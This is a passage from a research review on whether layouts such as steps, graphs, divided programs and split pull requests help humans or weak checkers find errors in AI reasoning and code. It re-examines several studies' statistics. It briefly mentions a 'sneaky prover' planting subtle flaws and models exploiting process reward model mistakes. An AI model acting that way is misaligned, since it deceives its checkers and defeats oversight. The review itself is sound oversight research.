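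*HoT* (2025) tested coloured highlights that link reasoning to facts in the question. Readers with highlights took nearly 25% less time than those without. They accepted 84.5% of correct answers but rejected only 54.8% of wrong ones.

Zhou and colleagues also make mistakes in the statistics they report. They give the same result, H(3) = 13.12 and p = 0.004, for three different measures (accuracy, localisation and time), so at least two of these are presumably copying errors. One of the follow-up tests for localisation has a value of 300.8, but the statistic it uses can only be a multiple of 0.5. The percentages may still be right, but someone should rerun the tests on the original data.

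Zhou and colleagues found no significant difference between layouts for any single error type, and they take this as a sign that the benefits apply to all types. They had too little data to support that conclusion. Each student saw one solution per error type, so each layout had only about 31 judgements of each type. Even a difference as large as the overall one between text and graph would be only about 1.2 standard errors.

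One of the nine types was a missing step. A layout can make the existing steps clearer, but the reader still has to notice that one is missing. A graph might help by leaving a visible gap, or an arrow might hide the gap by connecting the steps on either side. The study is too small to show which happens.

### Six formats from six prompts

*Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (Lim, Shin and Hong, 2026) compared formats produced by different prompts. GPT-5 solved each problem six times, once per format, so the content and length of the reasoning changed along with its structure. In the direct format, it answered without being told to reason first, while in plain chain of thought it reasoned step by step. The other prompts had it sample several solutions and take a majority vote, write a plan and then carry it out, answer a series of sub-questions, or fill in a general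 template.

The problems came from three public datasets: GSM8K (grade-school maths), BBH (logic and other reasoning puzzles) and HotPotQA (factual questions that require combining several passages). Lim and colleagues kept only the 27 of 140 problems that GPT-5 got right in all six formats. They then planted a single error, either a wrong calculation or a wrong premise, in some of the solutions.

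Fifty people took part. In the error-finding task, each judged one problem in all six formats, some with a planted error and some without. The table gives the published counts. Its last column includes only faulty solutions where the participant named a step.

| Format | Missed errors | False alarms | Faulty step identified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 1 of 26 | 3 of 24 (12.5%) | 15 of 25 (60.0%) |
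| Plain chain of thought | 2 of 24 | 2 of 26 (7.7%) | 21 of 22 (95.5%) |
| Several solutions and a vote | 3 of 46 | 13 of 104 (12.5%) | 30 of 41 (73.2%) |
| Plan, then solve | 1 of 24 | 5 of 26 (19.2%) | 12 of 21 (57.1%) |
| Sub-questions | 2 of 26 | 5 of 24 (20.8%) | 19 of 21 (90.5%) |
| Template | 1 of 27 | 4 of 23 (17.4%) | 12 of 23 (52.2%) |

Lim and colleagues conclude that plain chain of thought best supports verification. It had the fewest false alarms and the best localisation, but also the highest rate of missed errors. That rate, 8.3%, represents only two missed errors, and no format had more than three.

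The false-alarm result is almost as fragile. Plain chain of thought had three fewer false alarms than the sub-question format, a gap that could easily arise by chance. Lim and colleagues report no significance tests, but Fisher's exact test on their counts gives a p-value of about 0.24. They also counted "I cannot determine" answers as false alarms, although that is a milder mistake than rejecting a sound solution.

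The two formats were also tested on different mixes of problems. For HotPotQA, the researchers planted errors only in the sub-question and template formats, so every chain-of-thought solution to a HotPotQA problem was sound. If each dataset had a third of the participants, about 17 of the 26 sound chain-of-thought solutions came from HotPotQA, and fewer of the sound sub-question solutions did. A difference in false alarms could therefore come from the problems rather than the formats. The comparison with plan-then-solve avoids this difficulty because the researchers planted errors in the same datasets for both formats. The false alarm counts in that comparison were 2 of 26 and 5 of 26.

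Localisation differed more. Participants identified the faulty step in 21 of 22 cases with plain chain of thought and in 12 of 21 with plan-then-solve. This difference is unlikely to be due to chance alone (p is about 0.004, before correcting for multiple comparisons). But the plan-then-solve result depends on only six planted errors, which may have been unusual. Of the 12 participants who found the right step, none chose the error type that the researchers had assigned to it, compared with 10 of 21 for plain chain of thought. A plan may also mention a wrong figure that the solution later uses, which would give readers two reasonable places to mark the error.

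Seeing the same problem six times must have helped participants too, whereas someone checking a chatbot's answer usually sees only one version. By the fourth or fifth version, a participant would probably know the answer and could compare the new solution with earlier ones. The random order spread this advantage across the formats, but the repetition helps explain why people missed so few errors.

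### Preference and performance

Lim and colleagues emphasise that people preferred formats that served them less well, but the votes for overall usefulness don't establish much of a preference. Plan-then-solve came first with 13 out of 50 votes, and plain chain of thought and sub-questions got 11 each.

When asked which format made errors easiest to detect, 16 people chose plain chain of thought and 9 chose sub-questions, which broadly fits the results. But when asked which format made them most confident in deciding whether to trust the reasoning, 16 chose plan-then-solve, 15 chose sub-questions and only 4 chose plain chain of thought. Plans and sub-questions seem to have made people more confident in judging solutions without making them better at it.

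*Improving LLM Interpretability with User-Centric Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Schröppel, 2026) found a clearer gap between opinion and performance. In the study, a model wrote each step so that a reader could check it without the rest of the solution. Each step included its goal, premises and result, with references to the earlier steps it relied on. Readers could click these references to highlight the earlier steps.

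Eighty people each judged four GSM8K solutions, two right and two wrong. Thirty-seven people saw the self-contained steps, and 43 saw ordinary chain-of-thought text.

| Measure | Self-contained steps | Ordinary text |
|---|---|---|
| Usefulness, out of 7 | 5.83 | 5.43 |
| Ease of use, out of 7 | 6.09 | 5.69 |
| Correct verdicts | 62% | 68% |
| People who caught at least one error | 13 of 37 | 24 of 43 |

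The differences in usefulness and ease of use were statistically significant, but the difference in correct verdicts was not. The last row is based on the number of people for whom Schröppel could calculate a success rate for corrections. The difference in that row has a p-value of about 0.06 by a standard test, so the structured version may have made errors harder to catch.

Schröppel suggests that length cancelled out the benefits. The structured solutions were about 1,090 tokens (short pieces of text) long, compared with 345 for the ordinary ones. Some of the extra length was markup that readers didn't see, but the reasoning itself was also longer because each step had to repeat its context. Fact-checkers face a similar trade-off when they add context to each claim.

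Students in Zhou and colleagues' study, by contrast, gave the one-step-at-a-time layout fairly low ratings for understanding and spotting errors, yet they found more errors with it than with plain text. A designer who relied on user ratings could therefore reject a layout that helps people find errors or adopt one that doesn't.

### Whether readers can tell which steps depend on which

To check a step in context, a reader has to work out which earlier steps it relies on. Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025) tested a related skill in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts* by asking whether people can tell which earlier sentence influenced what a model wrote next.

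They used the long reasoning that DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-32B write before answering. They removed one earlier sentence at a time and had the model rewrite a later one, called the target, with all randomness switched off. If the new sentence meant something different, the target depended on the sentence they had removed. In symbols, let $E$ be the maths problem and all the reasoning before the target, and let $E - s$ be the same text without sentence $s$. The target depends on $s$ if

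$$M(E - s) \not\approx M(E),$$

where $M$ gives the next sentence the model writes, and $\not\approx$ means that the two sentences differ in meaning.

Eighty people with university degrees answered 50 questions based on easy maths problems. Each question asked which one of four earlier sentences affected a target sentence, and showed how the target would begin without that earlier sentence. Participants averaged 29%, compared with 25% for guessing, and nobody scored above 48%. Taking longer over a question didn't help.

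Agreement among participants was also a poor guide to the right answer. At least half of them chose the same answer on 25 of the questions, and that answer was right on 10 (40%). (The abstract gives 42%, which isn't possible with 25 questions.) Participants' accuracy was 38% for DeepSeek-R1 and 21%, which is below chance, for Qwen3.

In one example, the problem says that James runs three 60-metre sprints three times a week. The test asks which earlier sentence in the model's reasoning led to the target sentence, "Each sprint is 60 meters." The right answer is "Hmm, let me break this down step by step," because without that sentence the model planned its next move instead of stating the distance. Most readers would probably choose the earlier sentence that gives the length of each sprint, but removing it made no difference, presumably because the model could still read the number in the problem.

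So the low score doesn't show that people can't follow an argument. A reader could fail every question of this kind and still notice that James runs 540 metres a week, not 450. To check an answer, a reader needs to judge whether each step follows logically from its premises, whatever prompted the model to write it. The low score matters more for people who read the reasoning to learn why a model reached its answer. Someone looking for a hidden motive, for example, could easily pick the wrong sentence.

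Lim and colleagues asked participants which step introduced an important supporting fact, rule or check, which is closer to what a checker needs to know. Agreement was close to chance for plain chain of thought (a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.07) and for sub-questions (0.05). Yet people were best at locating planted errors in these two formats, so readers can evidently find a wrong calculation without agreeing on how the steps fit together. They would probably need to understand the structure better to find a faulty link between two correct steps, but neither Lim and colleagues nor Schröppel planted errors of that kind.

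Some systems diagram how reasoning steps depend on each other. For *When the Chain Breaks* (2026), Chen, Sritharan and colleagues surveyed nine experienced users of reasoning models, four of whom said they couldn't trace conclusions back to their premises. The researchers built a tool that uses a language model to identify each step's premises, then shows them in a diagram with warnings on suspicious steps. It's designed for reasoning with dozens of steps or more, where a diagram should help most. Sixteen people who tried the tool were positive about it in interviews, but the evaluation didn't compare their accuracy with that of people reading plain text.

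Diagrams like this are less useful if links are wrong or missing. Chen, Sritharan and colleagues adopted a method for finding premises that had found 90% of them in an earlier study. If the model leaves out a link, the reader may never check it, and a neat diagram could make readers less likely to suspect that something is missing.

### Why the results might differ

The studies disagree partly because their plain versions differed. In Zhou and colleagues' study, the plain version was a page of text without a summary, colours or controls. Lim and colleagues presented all six formats as separate steps, including plain chain of thought. Their best format was therefore already divided into steps, and the formats that did worse added a plan or another layer of structure. It's quite possible that dividing a solution into steps helps but adding a plan doesn't.

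The amount of text may matter too. Zhou and colleagues' layouts rearranged the same reasoning and added only a short summary, while Schröppel's steps made the solution much longer. Plans and sub-questions also give people more to read and more places to suspect an error. Whether a layout helps or hurts might depend on whether it reduces searching or adds material to search through. This explanation fits all three studies, but none of them tested it. *Not Too Short, Not Too Long* (2026), which studied how answer length affects error detection, couldn't separate length from reading time.

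Another possibility is that structure makes readers more suspicious. Suppose a structured layout leads them to reject 85% of faulty solutions instead of 75%, but also 20% of sound ones instead of 8%. Accuracy rises from 76.7% to 84.5% if nine solutions in ten are faulty, as in Zhou and colleagues' study, but falls from 83.5% to 82.5% if half are. The same change in behaviour would therefore improve results in one study and slightly worsen them in another. Suspicion can't be the whole explanation, because Zhou and colleagues' students also got much better at naming the faulty step.

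The studies also used different kinds of errors. Zhou and colleagues used planted errors, as did Lim and colleagues, whose participants missed fewer than one in ten. Schröppel used mistakes the model had made itself. In that study, 24 of the 37 people shown structured steps caught neither of their two errors, so that group missed at least 65% of the faulty solutions. The group shown ordinary text missed at least 44%. The model gets only about 4% of GSM8K problems wrong, so its mistakes probably came from unusually tricky or ambiguous problems. A tidier layout may do little to help if the difficulty is in understanding the question.

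### No direct test with hurried readers

None of these studies tests whether someone with 45 seconds finds more errors when a solution is in marked steps than when the same solution is in continuous prose. That is the most important question for a weak checker with little time, and there appears to be no published experiment on it, although one could exist outside the preprints where most of this research appears. The 45-second experiment by Kirchner and colleagues compared solutions from differently trained models. The layout studies either let people take their time or don't report a time limit.

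A short time limit could change the ranking of the layouts. The students in Zhou and colleagues' study averaged more than 45 seconds with each of the four layouts, so many of them would have run out of time. Clicking through steps might then become a disadvantage, because a reader could be cut off before reaching the faulty one. A graph might let that reader go straight to a suspicious calculation.

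Schröppel's study is probably the closest to a comparison of marked steps with free-form text, but its two versions differed in content and length. A direct test would use identical sentences in both layouts. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in missed errors from 30% to 20%, it would need about 290 judgements of faulty solutions per layout. It would need a similar number of judgements of sound solutions to detect the same change in false alarms.

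| Study | Faulty solutions judged per layout | Sound solutions judged per layout |
|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues | about 281 | about 31 |
| Lim and colleagues | 24 to 46 | 23 to 104 |
| Schröppel | 74 and 86 | 74 and 86 |

Only Zhou and colleagues come close, and only for faulty solutions. These numbers are also based on every judgement being independent, so a study in which each person judges several solutions would need somewhat more.

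Theory can't make up for the lack of human data. In the analysis by Zhang and colleagues, small checks have an advantage only if each check is easy enough to offset the reduced effort spent on it and the added chances for error. They note that nobody has yet measured how reliably human reviewers carry out such checks.

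## Dividing programs and code changes for human reviewers

Long before language models could write code, programmers made it easier to understand by dividing programs into functions and large changes into several smaller ones. Code also has an advantage over prose, because researchers can run a program before and after dividing it to test whether it still does the same thing.

### Measuring how much a division helps

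Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Task Decomposition to Assist Humans in Competitive Programming*, looked for the ways of dividing a program that most help a person repair it. In competitive programming, contestants solve puzzles by writing short programs that must pass hidden tests. GPT-4 wrote a program for each puzzle, and a model then rewrote it as several functions, each with a description of its task. The rewritten program had to give the same outputs as the original on the test cases, so that it kept the original's bugs.

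They call their measure of a division's usefulness its assistive value. If $A_d$ is the divided program and $A_d^t$ is the version a person has after working on it for time $t$, the assistive value is

$$\eta(A_d) = \int_0^T \text{eval}(A_d^t)\,dt,$$

where $\text{eval}$ is the share of tests that the program passes and $T$ is the time allowed. Suppose two versions of a program each pass 40% of the tests at first, and people have 30 minutes to repair them. If someone fixes the first version completely after 10 minutes, its value is 0.4 × 10 + 1 × 20 = 24. If the second takes 25 minutes, its value is 0.4 × 25 + 1 × 5 = 15. A version that nobody improves scores 12.

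To find out what raises assistive value, the researchers had programmers repair different divisions of the same programs and write down how each division had helped or hindered them. They picked five pairs of divisions in which one had clearly been more useful than the other, and put these pairs into GPT-4's prompts as examples. For each new program, GPT-4 then criticised a first attempt at dividing it, wrote improved versions, and chose the version it predicted would have the highest assistive value.

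Programmers did no better than chance at this choice. When three of them voted on which of two divisions would be easier to repair, without repairing either, they were right 49.5% of the time. Picking the version with fewer branches per function was right 48.4% of the time. GPT-4 was right 66.7% of the time without the examples and 78.1% with them.

One simple rule turned every loop and "if" statement into its own function. This produced more functions than GPT-4's method did, and simpler ones, but people repaired programs less successfully with them.

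### What the programmers repaired

Thirty programmers took part, for a total of 177 hours. Eleven were experts, including six medallists from national or international programming olympiads, and 19 were non-experts who could rarely solve hard problems. The test used 30 problems.

| | Fully repaired, undivided | Fully repaired, divided |
|---|---|---|
| Non-experts | 30.0% (9 of 30) | 63.3% (19 of 30) |
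| Experts | 56.7% (17 of 30) | 90.0% (27 of 30) |

Dividing the programs raised the share of problems that non-experts solved by 33.3 percentage points, more than doubling the number they solved. The abstract's phrase "33.3% more problems" understates this gain. Non-experts with divided programs repaired two more than experts with undivided ones, too small a difference to show that either group did better. Dividing the programs also cut the time non-experts needed to reach an average of 68% of tests passed from 40 minutes to 12, and the speed-up for experts was 2.4 times. It isn't clear how long people had, because the instructions were to stop after 30 minutes but some repairs in the results took more than an hour.

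Almost all the benefit came from hard problems, which the researchers defined as those that took non-experts more than 40 minutes to repair. If they measured those times on the undivided programs, this definition exaggerates the benefit, because some problems will have taken that long by chance and would have gone faster on a second attempt even undivided.

Two examples suggest that a good division can expose errors that aren't inside any of the parts. In one, the divided program had separate functions for two special cases, `check_zero_piles` and `check_same_piles`, and people who saw them side by side noticed that a third case was missing. In the other, a function called `toggle_single_door` made it clear that the program treated each door independently, although the doors in the puzzle affected one another. Omissions like the first error and faulty assumptions about how things are connected,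 like the second, are the two kinds of error that are hardest to catch with a list of atomic claims.

### Repairing errors and detecting them

The study tested its human participants on fixing errors. The researchers had removed every problem that GPT-4's program solved, so all 30 programs were faulty, and participants knew that their job was to debug them. They could submit multiple attempts and were finished once a program passed all the hidden tests. Repairing a program usually requires finding the bug, so the results are indirect evidence that dividing programs helps people locate bugs. But participants never had to decide whether a program was correct, and the study could not measure false alarms because it included no correct programs.

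Only models were tested on judging whether programs were correct. GPT-4's accuracy at judging its own programs rose from 10.2% to 42.9% on one set of problems and from 26.7% to 62.5% on another. When the weaker GPT-3.5 judged GPT-4's programs on the first set, its accuracy rose from 6.1% to 22.4%. The models may have improved just by rejecting more programs. Only about 18% of GPT-4's programs in the first set and 6% in the second were correct to begin with, so if the tests had the same share of correct programs, a judge that rejected everything would have scored about 82% and 94%.

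Wen and colleagues also didn't test the subtle errors that people tend to overlook. That matters for a checker facing something like the sneaky prover, whose later solutions often had one well-placed flaw.

### One change or two

Code review is closer to what a weak checker does, because a reviewer has to decide whether anything is wrong at all. A programmer usually submits a change as a "pull request", which colleagues read and comment on before it becomes part of the shared code. A change is "tangled" if it mixes several purposes.

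di Biase, Bruntink and colleagues (2019), in *The effects of change decomposition on code review*, had 28 people review a change to a small Java game resembling Pac-Man. Twelve were professional developers and the rest were graduate students. The change was about 100 lines long, spread over seven files, and did two things. It gave one of the game's enemies new behaviour, and it moved a method shared by all the enemies into their parent class. Half the reviewers got both in a single pull request, and half got two pull requests with one purpose each. The researchers had planted three defects, so each group of 14 could have found 42 in total.

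| | One pull request | Two pull requests | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defects found | 20 | 17 | 0.6 |
| False alarms | 6 | 1 | 0.03 |
| Suggested improvements | 7 | 19 | 0.4 |
| Median review time | 13.9 minutes | 12.7 minutes | 0.66 |

Dividing the change didn't help people find defects, and both groups missed more than half of them. The study was too small to rule out a moderate effect in either direction. The published averages and standard deviations give a rough 95% interval from 0.8 fewer defects found per reviewer to 0.4 more.

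The evidence for a reduction in false alarms is weaker than the reported p-value suggests. The standard deviations imply that six different reviewers in the first group raised one false alarm each, compared with one reviewer in the second. Fisher's exact test on those counts gives a p-value of about 0.08. The researchers also ran several tests without correcting for multiple comparisons, a choice they defend in the paper.

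An earlier user study with students, by Tao and Kim (2015), had more favourable results. According to a summary by di Biase and colleagues, participants did better on review tasks when the changes were divided, and took about as long as with undivided changes.

Reviewers with the single pull request may have raised more false alarms because they looked at less of the surrounding code. Screen recordings showed that reviewers with two pull requests more often opened related files to see how the changed code fitted in. One reviewer with the single pull request complained that a method was used in only one class, when other classes used it too. Looking at those classes would have prevented the mistake. This explains only some of the difference, because three of the six false alarms from reviewers with the single pull request came from people who had looked at the context. The other three came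 from people who had gone straight from the purpose of the change to judging its correctness.

### Whether fewer false alarms count as better checking

If reviewers find the same number of defects and raise fewer false alarms, they have become better at telling good code from bad. Their warnings are also more likely to be correct. In the undivided group, 20 of the 26 reported defects were real (77%), compared with 17 of 18 (94%) in the divided group. Programmers are more likely to act on warnings they trust, and with fewer false alarms, a team could ask reviewers to be more suspicious.

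A less flattering reading is that the second group was more reluctant to call something a defect. It made far more suggestions, including eight about functional checks, compared with two in the first group. Some of these suggestions might have become false alarms if the reviewers had been more confident. The groups made similar numbers of comments overall, 33 and 37.

Missed defects matter most to someone relying on a review to keep bad code out, and dividing the change did not reduce them. Taking the counts at face value, it avoided five false alarms but let three more defects through. That is a good trade only if a missed defect is less than about 1.7 times as harmful as a false alarm, which might be true in a game for students but almost certainly isn't in software that controls payments or medical equipment. So I would treat this result as evidence of less wasted effort, not safer code,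 at least until a larger study measures the effect on missed defects.

### Useful divisions and logical ones

The two experiments divided code on different principles. Wen and colleagues selected divisions that had measurably helped people, while di Biase and colleagues followed the logic of the change. The first experiment found a large benefit and the second found almost none, but too much else differed to conclude that the principles explain this. GPT-4's original programs had almost no functions, so dividing them could add a lot of structure, and the divided versions came with descriptions of each part. The Java game was already well organised, and dividing the change only sorted its edits into two groups. People repairing programs could also run tests, while the reviewers mostly had to read.

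The better evidence for selecting divisions by usefulness comes from within the programming study, where GPT-4's selected divisions helped people more than its ordinary ones. The code review study also supports this, since reviewers given two pull requests rated the change as better structured but understood it no better and found no more defects.

### Reviewing AI-written code in parts

Both experiments predate the coding agents that now write large changes. *On the Use of Agentic Coding* (2025) found that nearly 40% of agent-written pull requests were tangled, combining several tasks, and that "too large" was among the top three reasons for rejecting them. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) found that AI reviewers were less likely to detect bugs in larger changes, with an odds ratio of 0.59. This result doesn't show that splitting a large change would help, because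 the pieces still have to work together.

No published experiment appears to count the errors people find in the same AI-written change both whole and divided into parts, and the closest studies measure something else.

In *Trust-Calibrated Code Review*, Heander, Sergeyuk and colleagues (2026) designed a review tool with professional developers. One of its views splits an agent's change into "chunks", the smallest sets of edits that can be applied without breaking the program or its tests. In a survey of 43 practitioners, this view got the highest rating of the three, 3.91 out of 5. But respondents had only watched a demonstration, and some programmers have been unable to predict which division would help them, which is a reason not to rely on such ratings.

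*AgentStepper* (2026) did count the errors people found, but these were errors in the coding agents themselves. Its tool lets people step through an agent's run and see each change to the code. On each of two tasks, three of the five people using the tool found the bug, compared with one person in the control group. In one of the bugs, an edit failed but the agent was told it had succeeded, which is easy to see when each step shows the actual change. The groups were far too small for a firm conclusion.

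In the largest test, agents did the repairs. Jiang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Runnable Commit Untangling for Coding Agents*, divided each of 453 agent-written changes that had broken something into a sequence of smaller changes, called commits. Two other agents then tried to fix the damage. With the divided history, one agent's success rate rose from 26.9% to 31.3% and the other's from 30.8% to 36.0%. Part of the gain probably came from an automatic search that ran the failing tests at different points in the sequence to find the commit that likely caused the problem.

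That search works only if the program runs after every commit, which limits how finely anyone can divide a change. In one example from the paper, one edit replaces the storage system "local" with "sqlite" in a list of options, and another changes the default from "local" to "sqlite". The two edits have to stay together because applying either one alone leaves a default that isn't on the list, and the program crashes. Between 21% and 37% of the histories from four other methods contained at least one version that wouldn't run.

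Descriptions of the parts can also mislead. In one attempt, an agent kept doubting a correct repair because it conflicted with a misleading commit description. A hurried human reviewer might make the same mistake, or read the description and skip the code.

Most automatic methods for dividing code changes aim to reproduce developers' original groupings. *AtomicCommitBench* (2026), for example, scores agents partly on how closely they match the original grouping in 800 real cases. This part of the score measures how well an agent imitates developers, not whether their groupings help reviewers find errors.

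Some developers divide the work before any code is written. In *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (2026), seven participants said they now ask for less code at a time. Ten admitted that they checked the generated code only superficially during the experiment. GitHub supports a similar practice with "stacked" pull requests, which split a feature into a chain of small changes, each building on the one before.

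InfoQ (2026) reports that Rootly, which makes software for managing outages, enforced small pull requests for two years and then dropped the rule because agents now write most of its code and tend to produce complete features. The company now prioritizes how much damage a change could do and how quickly engineers can switch it off or reverse it. This approach allows for errors that reviewers miss, but it protects only against those that someone notices after release.

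## Mathematical solutions labelled step by step

The small verifier in Kirchner and colleagues' game gave each solution a single score. A year earlier, another OpenAI team had paid people to judge solutions one step at a time. Each of these judgements is called a process label, whereas an outcome label records only whether the final answer is right. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) describes how the team collected PRM800K, a set of about 800,000 process labels on 75,000 solutions written by a version of GPT-4.

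### How people label a step

The researchers first trained the model to put each step on its own line. Labellers then marked each step positive, neutral or negative. Here is a made-up solution to a simple problem: a rectangle is twice as long as it is wide and has a perimeter of 36 cm, so what is its area?

| Step | Label |
|---|---|
| 1. Call the width w, so the length is 2w. | positive |
| 2. The perimeter is 2(w + 2w) = 6w. | positive |
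| 3. The perimeter is 36, so 3w = 36 and w = 12. | negative |
| 4. The length is 2 × 12 = 24 cm. | none |
| 5. The area is 12 × 24 = 288 square cm. | none |

Step 3 looks fine on its own, because 3w = 36 does give w = 12. But step 2 put the perimeter at 6w, so the equation should be 6w = 36, which makes the width 6 cm and the area 72 square cm. For most of PRM800K, labelling stopped at the first negative step, so labellers did not have to decide whether later steps, such as 4 and 5 here, were correct. Lightman and colleagues point out that this takes about as much work as judging a whole solution without an answer key, which also requires looking for the first mistake.

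Their paper describes the neutral label in two ways. In the main text, it is for doubtful cases, such as a subtly misleading step. In the appendix, it is for steps that are correct and easy to verify but make no progress, such as noting that a rectangle has four sides. A subtly misleading step would be neutral by the first description but probably negative by the second.

Unlike a person checking a chatbot's answer, the labellers also knew the correct final answer, though not how to reach it. In the main phase, the researchers mostly showed them wrong solutions that an earlier checking model had rated highly, and 13% of the solutions ended in the right answer. Before starting, each labeller had to agree with the researchers on at least 75% of 30 test questions.

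### Turning step labels into a score

Lightman and colleagues used the labels to train a process reward model, which estimates the probability that each step is correct. To score a whole solution, they multiply these probabilities:

$$\text{score} = p_1 \times p_2 \times \cdots \times p_n.$$

Multiplying the step probabilities is a softer version of the all-must-pass rule, and it also penalises length. A solution with twenty steps at 0.95 each scores 0.36. A solution with four steps at 0.99 and one at 0.5 scores 0.48, so it ranks higher even though one of its steps is as likely to be wrong as right. Using the lowest probability as the score instead gives 0.95 for the long solution and 0.5 for the short one. But the minimum doesn't reflect how doubt accumulates across steps. Twenty steps at 0.8 each would score 0.8, although the chance that all twenty are correct is about 1% if errors are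 independent.

Using the product or the minimum made little difference. When the reward model chose among 1,860 solutions to each of 500 test problems, it chose one with the right answer 78.2% of the time with the product and 77.6% with the minimum, a difference of three problems. Solutions to the same problem may not vary enough in length for the bias to matter.

### Process labels against final answers

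Uesato, Kushman and colleagues at DeepMind (2022) made the first thorough comparison of the two kinds of label in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*. They trained a 70-billion-parameter model on grade-school maths and measured how often its final answer was wrong and how often a solution with the right answer still contained a faulty step.

| Training | Wrong final answers | Faulty step despite right answer |
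|---|---|---|
| Rewarded for right answers only | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Imitated human solutions | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Imitation, plus a reward model trained on final answers | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Imitation, plus a reward model trained on process labels | 14.1% | 3.5% |

Teaching the model from worked solutions barely improved its final answers but made its steps much sounder. Process labels added little to a reward model trained on final answers. The gap between 4.4% and 3.5% is about two solutions, because people checked only 200 per model. One reason may be that the reward model trained on final answers had learned to check steps anyway. Its predictions matched the human process labels 85% of the time and the final-answer labels it had learned from 77% of the time. Uesato and colleagues warn that this result may be specific to maths, where wrong steps rarely lead to right answers.

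Lightman and colleagues got a clearer result six months later. Their reward models picked the best of 100 solutions to each of 234 questions from recent school exams and competitions. The model trained on process labels picked a correct answer 72.9% of the time, compared with 63.8% for the model trained on final answers and 61.3% for taking the most common answer. Because the two models were trained on different solutions, the researchers also ran smaller experiments in which both kinds of supervision used the same solutions and the large reward model supplied the labels instead of humans. Process supervision did better at every training set size.

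Lightman and colleagues attribute their disagreement with the DeepMind study by Uesato and colleagues, which had labels for only 1,560 solutions, to scale, because a few process labels seemed to work about as well as many outcome labels. Neither study tested whether step labels help a person find errors, and Lightman and colleagues counted a chosen solution as correct if its final answer was right, regardless of its steps.

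According to *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025), open reasoning models now learn largely from automatic checks of final answers, and later attempts to reward individual steps brought only limited gains. *VeriGate* (2026) warns that a model trained directly against a process reward model can learn to exploit the reward model's mistakes. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proposes training step checkers without step labels, by rewarding them only for judging the outcome correctly. Step labels are still needed to test whether any of these checkers can find an error.

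### Finding the first error

*ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) turned this into a standard test. A checker reads one of 3,400 solutions and names the earliest faulty step, or says that there is none. The score is the harmonic mean of its accuracy on faulty solutions and its accuracy on sound ones, so a checker can't do well by accepting or rejecting everything. When the test came out, OpenAI's o1-mini averaged 87.9, GPT-4o 61.9 and a small reward model trained on PRM800K 56.5. Another small reward model, trained on automatic estimates of whether each step tended to lead to the right answer, averaged 31.5. Human labels still seem to matter, since in *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) the best reward model on this test was again trained on many process labels, and a model trained on guessed labels did very badly.

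The problems range from grade-school sums to olympiad questions, but most have a single final answer, and the solutions came from fairly weak models. Pandit and colleagues built a harder test from 80 recent competition problems, most of them open-ended, with 200 solutions by GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4. Labelling the 1,860 steps took more than 500 hours. The table gives first-error scores for checkers that were run on both tests, and for GPT-5, which did best on the harder one.

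| Checker | ProcessBench | Hard2Verify |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B (process reward model) | 78.3 | 37.3 |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | 61.2 | 16.4 |
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 58.0 | 2.5 |
| Skywork-PRM-7B (process reward model) | 42.1 | 8.4 |
| GPT-5 | – | 69.7 |

Dividing a proof into steps does little to help a checker that can't tell sound steps from faulty ones. The weaker checkers failed by accepting almost everything. GPT-4.1's two published scores imply that, when it labelled every step, it accepted about 98% of the sound steps and caught only 14% of the faulty ones.

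Even GPT-5 was much better at noticing an error than at locating it. Its labels for individual steps scored 89.5 for judging whole solutions but 75.7 for finding the first faulty step. Labelling each step still helped, since GPT-5 scored only 69.7 when asked directly for the first error. Gemini 2.5 Pro gained more, rising from 52.5 to 62.8, but GPT-4.1 fell from 21.3 to 11.9. Of the 23 models tested both ways, 12 improved and 11 got worse. Pandit and colleagues conclude that step-by-step judgement tends to help strong checkers and can hurt weak ones, the reverse of what Hu and colleagues found when they split factual claims. The difference may be because splitting a compound claim produces simpler claims, while a step in an olympiad proof can be as hard to judge as the whole proof.

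Longer reasoning also helped, raising the small model gpt-oss-20B's score at labelling steps from 59.7 to 70.9. A majority vote over as many as 16 brief attempts gave no meaningful improvement. If people are similar, several hurried reviewers may not replace one careful reviewer.

Pandit and colleagues also found, somewhat encouragingly, that when the three models checked their own solutions, they usually judged a larger share of steps correctly than they had got right when writing them. This is a low bar, because a checker that accepted every step would judge correctly exactly the share that the author got right. The comparison also provides little evidence about weak checkers, since each model checked its own work.

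GPT-5 is more than a year old, and newer models probably score higher. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues, May 2026) reports that GPT-5.4 mini caught around 90% of the faulty steps in the same set of solutions when a step was counted as faulty if any of eight runs flagged it. Counting steps this way also adds false alarms.

### When the labellers disagree

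All these scores are calculated as if the human labels were correct. After removing unreliable labellers, Uesato and colleagues found 92% agreement on the first wrong step. For solutions with a right final answer, labellers agreed 87% of the time on whether every step was sound. Most such solutions are sound, so two people would agree about 80% of the time by chance. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.92 for the first task and only 0.34 for the second.

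The experts who labelled ProcessBench had doctoral-level training and could see a reference solution, but they still disagreed often. Three experts first labelled each solution, and more were added if those three disagreed. On the hardest set of problems, the first three agreed on 80% of the sound solutions and 48% of the faulty ones. These percentages exclude the roughly 30% of all solutions that the researchers discarded because no three of five experts gave the same answer. Some of the discarded solutions were probably the hardest to judge, so a checker's score on the rest may overstate how well it would do outside the benchmark.

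Right answers with faulty steps are also more common on harder problems. Among ProcessBench solutions with correct final answers, 3.5% contained an error on grade-school problems, compared with 51.8% on the hardest set. In an example from Uesato and colleagues, a baker aims to sell 120 crates of bread and sells 20, 15, 12 and 18. The model adds these to get 55 instead of 65, subtracts 55 from 120 to get 65, and then takes 65 as the number sold. The two mistakes cancel out, so it correctly concludes that he missed his target by 55 crates. Outcome labelling would count this solution as correct, as would any method that judges a step by whether it led to the right answer.

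### Solutions that correct themselves

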